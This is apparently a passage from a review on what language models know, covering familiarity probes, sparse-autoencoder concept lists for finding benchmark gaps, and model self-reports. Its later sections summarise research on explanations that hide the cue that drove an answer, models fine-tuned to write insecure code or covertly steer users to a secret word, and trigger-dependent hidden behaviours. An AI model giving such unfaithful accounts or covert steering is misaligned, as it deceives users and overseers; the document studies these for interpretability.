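Part of the contrast comes from how the errors were sorted. Associated errors are by definition those in which the model relied on the subject at least as much as it usually does when it is right, so it isn't surprising that they look like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, and point out that corrupting the activations at the subject's name, or at the end of the question, also affected correct answers and associated errors alike. These are different interventions,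 but they were applied to answers already selected for depending on the subject. An error that depended on the subject a little less than average would have gone into the other group. The safest reading is that these probes can barely detect some errors, and that the size of the gap depends on the cutoff used to sort them.

Associated errors are also less common than unassociated ones, even for famous subjects. In the group with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. So about 70% of the errors in this group were unassociated, the kind that stands out. In the group with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors.

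The team also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong, using 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors as examples to decline and 1,000 it had answered correctly as examples to answer. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When the model had drawn on what it had learned about the subject, it was no more likely to decline if its answer had been false than if it had been true. When the team trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had produced them.

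### The Bielik models

Brzezinka tested the Bielik models, a Polish family with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and measured familiarity and accuracy separately on the same names. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name referred to, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), and read the activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer.

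Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how concentrated a layer's activity is, which requires no labelled examples. One such measure, the inverse participation ratio, is $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the layer's total squared activation. The ratio is 1 if one neuron has all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. The table shows the results for athletes. Its last two columns give the number of famous athletes for whom a judging model accepted all five of a Bielik model's answers.

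| Model | Famous or invented: probe (AUC) | Famous or invented: concentration (AUC) | All answers right, strict judge | All answers right, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but the model couldn't describe a single famous athlete without an error under the strict standard. The strict judge also rejected some answers only because they were cut off at a length limit, so the lenient column is fairer. Even in that column, accuracy rises steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal is already near its maximum in the smallest model.

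The concentration measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00), which suggests that the signal does not come only from unusual letter combinations in invented names. The measures were worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82). A bank that used such a signal to screen questions about companies could tell that a name was unfamiliar to the model, but not reliably whether the company existed.

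Brzezinka found no reliable way to separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. One probe on the largest model scored 0.93, but only nine names were in the incorrect group. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the two groups were nearly equal in size under the most lenient threshold, a probe scored 0.58, lower than with shuffled labels. With 42 names, the study can't rule out a weak signal for correctness, but it does show that any such signal is much harder to find than the one for familiarity.

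The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. They declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented ones. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones, and seven famous ones. Both model families have the signal, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained them to respond.

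### Familiarity or truth

Most of this evidence points to a signal of familiarity. It is a strong indicator of whether a model has learned much about a name, but a weak one, or none at all, of whether a particular answer about a familiar name is true. Ferrando's team found a separate feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. This feature also responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, so it may be a more general sign of uncertainty. But the test questions covered both known and unknown names, so familiarity could account for part of the score.

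A signal of familiarity can easily be mistaken for a signal of truth, because most errors concern things the model has learned little about. In Cheang's data, 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. A signal that detected those with an AUC of 0.93 and was no better than guessing on the rest would score $0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.5 \approx 0.86$ on all errors together. Someone who saw only that figure could reasonably conclude that the model has an internal sense of truth. The probes scored up to 0.69 on associated errors, which leaves room for some information about truth, so the signal in these models is fairly described as a mixture of the two, mostly familiarity. The two studies with the most direct evidence for this mainly tested models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on short factual questions, and the balance could differ in much larger models.

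It is uncertain how well familiarity reflects the training data. Ferrando's team defined known names by the model's accuracy, Cheang's team used page views as a stand-in for frequency, and Brzezinka chose names that were famous or obscure in Poland. Chan and colleagues list as an open question whether models internally represent how often a name occurred. Researchers could use the models that Gottesman's team released to check how many mentions it takes for the unknown-name signal to switch off, because every mention in those models' training text is labelled.

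Even a perfect count of how often a name appears in the training data would not show whether the data included a particular fact about that person. If thousands of articles discussed a village mayor without giving her birthday, her name would look familiar, but the count would not show that the date was missing.

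## Can a list of the model's internal concepts show what is missing?

Sparse autoencoders learned lists of thousands of concepts from Gemma's activations, and the features that respond to known or unknown names are entries in those lists. One could go through such a list and check how well the model does on each concept. The list would supply the concepts to check, whereas searching the training text works only for a fact that someone has already named.

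### How an autoencoder makes the list

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons would be hard to read. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the activations instead. It takes the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ for one token at one layer, computes a strength for each of $K$ concepts, and rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

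In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one concept. There are many more concepts than numbers in $\mathbf{h}$, so the same vector can be rebuilt in many ways, and training has to favour those that use few concepts. One way is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{c} z_c.$$

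Suppose the penalty weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. Three concepts with a strength of 1 each might rebuild a vector perfectly, for a total loss of 0.3, all of it from the penalty. One concept with a strength of 2 might leave an error of 0.05 and add a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.25, so training leads to the single concept. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty but keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, for instance 64 out of 16,384, and sets the others to zero.

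Training produces numbered directions without names. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to label them. A language model reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a direction and writes a short description. Another model then reads the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the direction, and predicts which ones do. The label score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.

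### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such a list to examine both a model and the benchmarks that test it. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on every test item, and average each concept's strength over the item's tokens. Call the average for concept $c$ on item $i$ $s_{c,i}$.
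2. For each benchmark, add up a concept's averages over all items and divide by the mean of these sums across all concepts. This is the coverage score, and 1 means average coverage. A concept counts as missing from a set of benchmarks if its mean coverage score is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.
3. Average the model's marks on the items, giving more weight to items on which the concept was more active:

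$$\text{performance}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the mark for item $i$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall score is the mean over all benchmarks in which the concept was active.

Take a benchmark with three items and a concept labelled "declining a request".

| Item | Average activation | Mark | Activation × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
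| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2 | 0.3 |

The model got two of the three items right, but the concept's performance score is only $0.3/1.0 = 0.3$ because most of its activation was on the item the model got wrong. A concept active only on items 1 and 2 would score 1.

### Gaps in the tests

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the list, that were missing from all ten, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". All 314 came from the model's own activations, so the gaps are in the benchmarks rather than in the model.

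Many gaps of this kind don't matter. All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, but a mathematics test doesn't need to cover most of them. A language model used as a judge rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. High coverage can be irrelevant too, since one of the best-covered concepts was English Premier League football.

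Someone can check a suspected gap by searching the benchmark. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, the team found that a concept for Cuba and one for invasions or military conflict almost never occurred together in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. This led them to suspect that MMLU had no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they confirmed this with a keyword search and manual review. The team used the list to decide what to search for, but a person had to recognize the event from the two labels.

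### Gaps in the model

Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, maintaining professional boundaries, dates, cooking times, palindromes and addition. Its highest-scoring ones included loops in computer code and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Bohacek and colleagues connect this contrast to sycophancy, chatbots' known tendency to please the user, and think training models to follow instructions is probably part of the cause.

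The scores show that Llama did badly on items where the concept was active, not that it is bad at declining requests. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of questions to answer rather than requests to refuse. If Llama declined to answer a question about stereotypes and this was marked as wrong, the concept's score would fall because Llama declined too readily.

A concept can also score low because it is active mainly on hard questions. In the example, if item 3 were a long logic puzzle that most models get wrong, every concept active mainly on that item would score badly. The team acknowledges this problem and leaves adjusting for difficulty to future work.

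One way around it is to keep the question fixed and change only the concept. The team did this for "Foreign languages, names", which had a low score in Qwen3-4B. The model solved a logic problem in eight of ten runs when the two people in it had no names, and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. This is better evidence than the score alone, but it comes from a single problem. There was also no version with English names, so it's unclear whether foreign names caused the drop or any names would have.

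The scores change little when some test items are removed. The team repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items, and the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. Removing the items most strongly associated with the 100 best concepts lowered the median performance score by 0.6% on average, and doing the same for the 100 worst raised it by 1.3%. These checks rule out dependence on a few test items, but they would not detect a concept that is confounded with difficulty.

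Neither kind of gap measures the training data. A weak concept may have been rare in the training text, but later training or hard questions could also explain its score. Computing the coverage score on a sample of the training text instead of a benchmark would show how often that text activates each concept, but this requires access to the text and would cover only concepts already on the list.

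### Concepts that cannot appear

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a concept that the model does not represent at all. Suppose a language model was trained on text written before instalment apps existed. A question about debts to these apps would activate related concepts, such as loans, shopping and phones. If the model answered wrongly, the scores for those concepts would fall slightly, and no entry on the list would point to the apps.

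A concept can also be missing from the list even though the model represents it, because the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

Rare concepts, which would especially interest someone looking for gaps, are the most likely to be lost in this way. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. The most common directions were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. This makes sense because the reconstruction error is an average over all examples, so ignoring a concept that occurs once in 300,000 barely raises it.

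### Another seed, another list

Even for concepts that an autoencoder could learn, the list depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each concept in one list with a concept in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

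For a small model, Pythia 160M, two lists of about 32,000 concepts each had only 42% of their concepts in common. For Llama 3 8B, two lists of about 131,000 had 30% in common. Even across nine lists for Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a list had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor whose list lacked that concept might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

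Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account of what varies in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each concept reappeared, using a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. About half of the concepts reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable concepts were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing the unstable concepts hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage.

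The team also found that the unstable concepts from different runs lie in largely the same region of activation space. Two autoencoders may divide the same information into different concepts, much as two people can describe any position on a flat field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other northeast and southeast. A concept's absence from one autoencoder's list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

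Lists can be made more stable in at least two ways. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above had almost no unstable concepts, but they reproduced 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active concepts. The second way is to pool the concepts from several runs, remove near-duplicates and keep those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the team's pooled lists reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. For finding gaps, though, it may be better to keep the unstable concepts too, since discarding rare ones would make the list less complete.

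### The autoencoder's own training data

An autoencoder learns from the activations a model produces while processing a collection of text, which is often not the text the model was trained on. That collection can have its own gaps. If it contains nothing about village mayors, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a concept for them, no matter how much the language model learned about them in training.

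The list of concepts also depends on how much text the autoencoder is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of concepts closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction of the model's activations was already close to the reference at 5 million. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while its list of concepts is still changing. More training doesn't solve this entirely, since in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup about 8% of concepts were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

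Choosing which activations to keep so that a list is easier to read can make the list a less faithful account of the activations. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations to be as different from each other as possible, label scores were higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but random selection gave better reconstruction.

### Convincing labels

A convincing label doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, a test much like the randomization tests for heatmaps. The label scores were often similar to those for trained models, especially for larger models.

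The concepts in the random networks differed from those in trained networks. They mostly responded to one token or a few, and they didn't become more complex in later layers. A random network still turns each percent sign into the same starting vector, so an autoencoder can find a "percent sign" concept even though the network has learned nothing. When the team replaced the starting vectors with fresh noise at every token, the label scores fell to about chance. Checking whether concepts reappear across seeds works better here, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of concepts that reappeared collapsed on a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though label scores could stay high.

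Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each concept's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this version had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also did about as well as the fully trained one when the team used its concepts to edit facts in the model's output.

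This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction that it learned. That is far more than two random directions would share in a space with thousands of dimensions. The stricter version, with directions fixed completely, is more informative. It matched the trained autoencoder at picking out known categories of text with a single concept (0.70 accuracy for both in one setting) but was worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74). The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of the method itself, and the mixed scores support that reading.

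Researchers can't easily use standard tests to pick the best list. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the usual collection of such tests. Two failed badly. At some settings their scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, and on artificial data one ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other four did better but mostly couldn't distinguish similar autoencoders. The most reliable measure checks how well a few concepts identify known categories in 113 datasets. It tests only for concepts someone has already named, so a good score doesn't show that the list is complete.

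### Comparing two models' lists

A second model could help with the problem of absent concepts. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama's answers using activations and concepts from Gemma 2 2B. The two sets of scores had similar distributions, and the weakest concepts had similar themes. For example, Llama's list had "Explaining time requirements and duration" near the bottom, and Gemma's had "Dates and numeric sequences".

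The team presents this as a sign of robustness and as a way to study models that have no autoencoder. The result also suggests that the themes depend more on what the test items are about than on Llama's particular internals. But that makes the method more useful for finding absent concepts. If a newer model has a concept for instalment apps, its activations can be used to pick out the test items about them, and the older model's scores on those items will show whether it has a gap. This works even if the older model doesn't represent the concept, but the tests must include such items.

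Looking for entries that are on only one model's list is much less reliable. The Llama list was 2.8 times as long as Gemma's, so one broad concept in Gemma might correspond to several narrow ones in Llama. The team found matching themes but not one-to-one matches. Two lists for the same model may share only 30% to 42% of their concepts, so most unmatched entries are probably not evidence of what either model lacks. An auditor would at least have to compare several lists for each model first, to see how many mismatches arise by chance.

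A more direct check would be to take a concept from one model, collect passages that do and don't activate it, and train a probe on the other model's activations to tell the two sets apart. If the probe fails, that is better evidence of a missing concept than an unmatched entry is. Even then, the comparison can find only concepts that one of the two models has learned, and models trained on similar web text may well lack the same concepts.

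## Can a model say in words what it knows and does not know?

Probing a language model's activations requires access to its weights and a good deal of work, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether it knows a village mayor's birthday, how sure it is, or why it gave an answer, and get a fluent reply. How much the reply reveals about the model depends on how the model produced it.

A model's reply to a question about its own knowledge might depend on its internal state, as "I'm hungry" depends on a sensation that other people can't feel. Or it might repeat what people usually write when asked such a question, since the training text contains many examples of people explaining themselves. Either kind of reply can be true, but only the first would change if the internal state did.

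### A sum and its explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a case that points to imitation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They traced the computation with a replacement model, a second network that approximates parts of the first using features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The replacement model shows which features strengthen which others.

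The model calculated the sum by two parallel routes. One estimated its size: a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the team then asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The traced routes include the sum of the last digits, but no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through whatever weight changes reduced its errors.

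The replacement model is imperfect, and the team finds a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tries, so it could have missed a carrying step. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks it after a sum often wants a justification, and the schoolbook method is a correct one. But a user who took the reply as a description of the model's computation would be mistaken.

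### Stated confidence

Statements about knowledge are easier to check, because one can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 50 right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these differences over all $N$ answers:

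$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big| = \tfrac{100}{200}(0.20) + \tfrac{100}{200}(0.10) = 0.15,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence reveals its knowledge gaps. A model that gets 60% of questions right and gives 60% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which facts it lacks.

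*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts early work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), which showed that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that several models could learn a different task, predicting whether they knew an answer. Ordinary training makes a base model's next-word probabilities well calibrated, but *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't imply the model can predict, before answering, whether it knows.

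Kadavath's team suggests two signs that a model draws on its internal state when it predicts whether it knows an answer. The first is that its predictions still work on questions very unlike those used to train it to make them. This sign seems weak, because a model could also make predictions on new questions from how famous their subjects are, which is public information. The second is that the model predicts its own knowledge better than another model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. The team tried this second test with models of GPT-3's generation and got mixed but generally positive results.

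Even with complete access to its own internal state, a model could not always tell its errors from its correct answers, because errors that rest on a learned association, like some of those in Cheang's data, can produce internal states much like those behind correct answers. In such cases, it could truthfully report only a strong association.

Later training can change what a model states about its knowledge without changing the knowledge. Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 marks on average, so training for high marks favors guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses one mark, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai's complaint about benchmarks is based on this effect. How readily a chatbot declines to answer therefore depends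 partly on how its developers trained it, as the contrast between Bielik and Gemma suggested.

### Statements about training

A chatbot may name a month when asked when its training data ends. Binder and colleagues consider a sentence like "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" unlikely to come from introspection, because it probably appears in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. The same reasoning applies to a cutoff date that the developer supplied. The date may be accurate, but the chatbot is repeating what the developer stated.

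A model that isn't told its training cutoff date would have to infer it from how much it knows about recent months. The inferred date would probably be too early, because people go on writing about events for years, so text collected up to June contains less about May than text collected later would. A better check is to ask the model about events from each month and see where its accuracy falls, which doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. Even an exact cutoff date doesn't show whether an older fact, such as a mayor's birthday, was in the training data.

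Models can, however, report some things about their training that the training data does not state. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models then described it. One model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, one to write code with security holes, and others to steer a conversation until the user says a secret word. Then they asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or had the model pick the secret word from a list of ten. They counted 100% of the answers as self-aware for risk, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

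The mechanism may be shallow. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same rates (100%, 87%, 66% and 61%) by adding a single learned vector to the original model's activations instead of fine-tuning its weights. Vectors from the wrong task gave only about 10% to 22%. A vector that makes everything about risk more attractive would shift both the model's choice of gamble and its answer to "risk or safety?" without the model needing to examine its own choices. The team suggests that models may adopt "personas" that fit a context.

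The reports are also less dependable where an auditor would need them most. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the effects weaken when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. Coverage gaps pose a further problem. A model's answers can reflect the shift in activations caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but a topic absent from the training text causes no such shift.

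### Reasons in writing

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning mentions what drove the answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. The models then favored the first option on new questions, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for choosing it and didn't mention its position.

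Later studies plant a cue such as a suggested answer, remove it, and see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes, the cue mattered, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. As with the planted hospital tags, the researchers know the right explanation because they planted the cue. But these experiments test one known cue at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hase and Potts (2026) found that a method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

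Karvonen's team therefore looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users. A second model flags unexpected behaviour, then tests explanations for it by editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a script with a function that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. With the numbers renamed "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

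The team then trained models to predict such results for their own responses. After responding, the model answered a yes-or-no question such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?" The right answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Training improved the predictions substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. Training models to write open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results. This is a limitation because a yes-or-no question helps only someone who already suspects the cause, and that person could edit the prompt and run the model again instead.

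Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the improvement comes from access to internal states. An earlier result from Binder's team is another reason for caution. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its own answers, and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

### Predicting oneself

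Comparing a model with an outsider in this way is the usual test for privileged access, the ability to learn something about one's own state that others can't learn from the same evidence. On other tasks, Binder and colleagues found that models had a clear advantage over outsiders. They asked each model about properties of replies it hadn't given, such as the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

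Researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of questions about it. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Nor can a shortage of examples, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000.

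The predictions also reflected how often a model would give each reply. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training used only each model's most likely reply, yet on one such task it reduced the average deviation between Llama's predicted percentages and the correct ones from 23.0 to 8.7. The model trained as an outsider still had an average deviation of 21.3.

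Binder's team thinks the model works out its reply internally and then reads the letter from it. That would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this is privileged access but not that it is introspection in a strong sense, because the model only carries its usual computation one step further and doesn't need to represent its own state. For knowledge gaps, this distinction matters less than the fact that the model is predicting which answer it would give, while a user wants to know whether that answer is true.

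Other comparisons have had mixed results. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, though they used only clearly low and clearly high temperatures. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* tested this by asking models to judge sentences written by themselves and by other models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own settings no better than other models' settings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, so a model asked to write something wild might report a high temperature even when the setting was low.

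*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favorable result. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, showed it too. A model's explanations may also reflect its general leanings, which would help other models predict its next answer even if its stated reason for the last one was invented.

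Singh and colleagues re-examined a test that directly concerns knowledge, in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured from the activations how strong the stored fact and the false one each remained, then asked the models to predict each measurement on a three-level scale. For the stored fact, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome", with no activations from later layers, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on properties such as how common the names are.

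### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by changing the model's internal state directly, so the model can't infer the change from its input. He records the model's activations for "Tell me about dust", subtracts the average activations for other words, and adds the difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation. He tells the model that a researcher may inject a thought and asks whether it detects one. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection and names the concept before the word has otherwise appeared in its own output, where it could read it.

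Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. To check whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose right answer was no, and found no such effect.

The success rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. In some failures, the model denied detecting anything even though the concept shaped its words. In one such denial, it added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may make up further details, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

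Singh and colleagues object that in this experiment "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

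They couldn't test Claude itself, because outsiders can't edit its activations. Their result undermines the idea that the model monitors its activations, but it doesn't contradict Lindsey's main finding, since a model that names the injected word must be getting the word from its activations. A general sense that something is odd could still help detect unfamiliar questions, but neither study tested that.

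### Training a model to describe its activations

If models rarely describe their internals well unprompted, researchers can train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and other models, to take each direction as input, as if it were a word, and describe what kind of text activates it. The first column of results gives a judging model's score for descriptions of new directions. The second shows how well the descriptions predicted where whole activation vectors, rather than single directions, would be active. Both are out of 100.

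| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New concepts | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known concept | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, since the much larger 70B model did worse than the small model on itself. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well as the small model. Any model whose activations use nearly the same format seems to have the advantage. The 70B model's scores also support this, because they rose sharply after the team trained a conversion between the two formats.

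The training labels came from an automatic procedure, and Heap's team found that such labels can score well even on networks with random weights. A trained explainer may therefore learn to write plausible labels along with correct ones. It can also describe only directions that someone supplies, a limit it shares with the list of concepts it learns from.

### The part that reaches words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal states a model can put into words at all. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes from that point on. For each layer $\ell$, it averages over positions and a thousand prompts:

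$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

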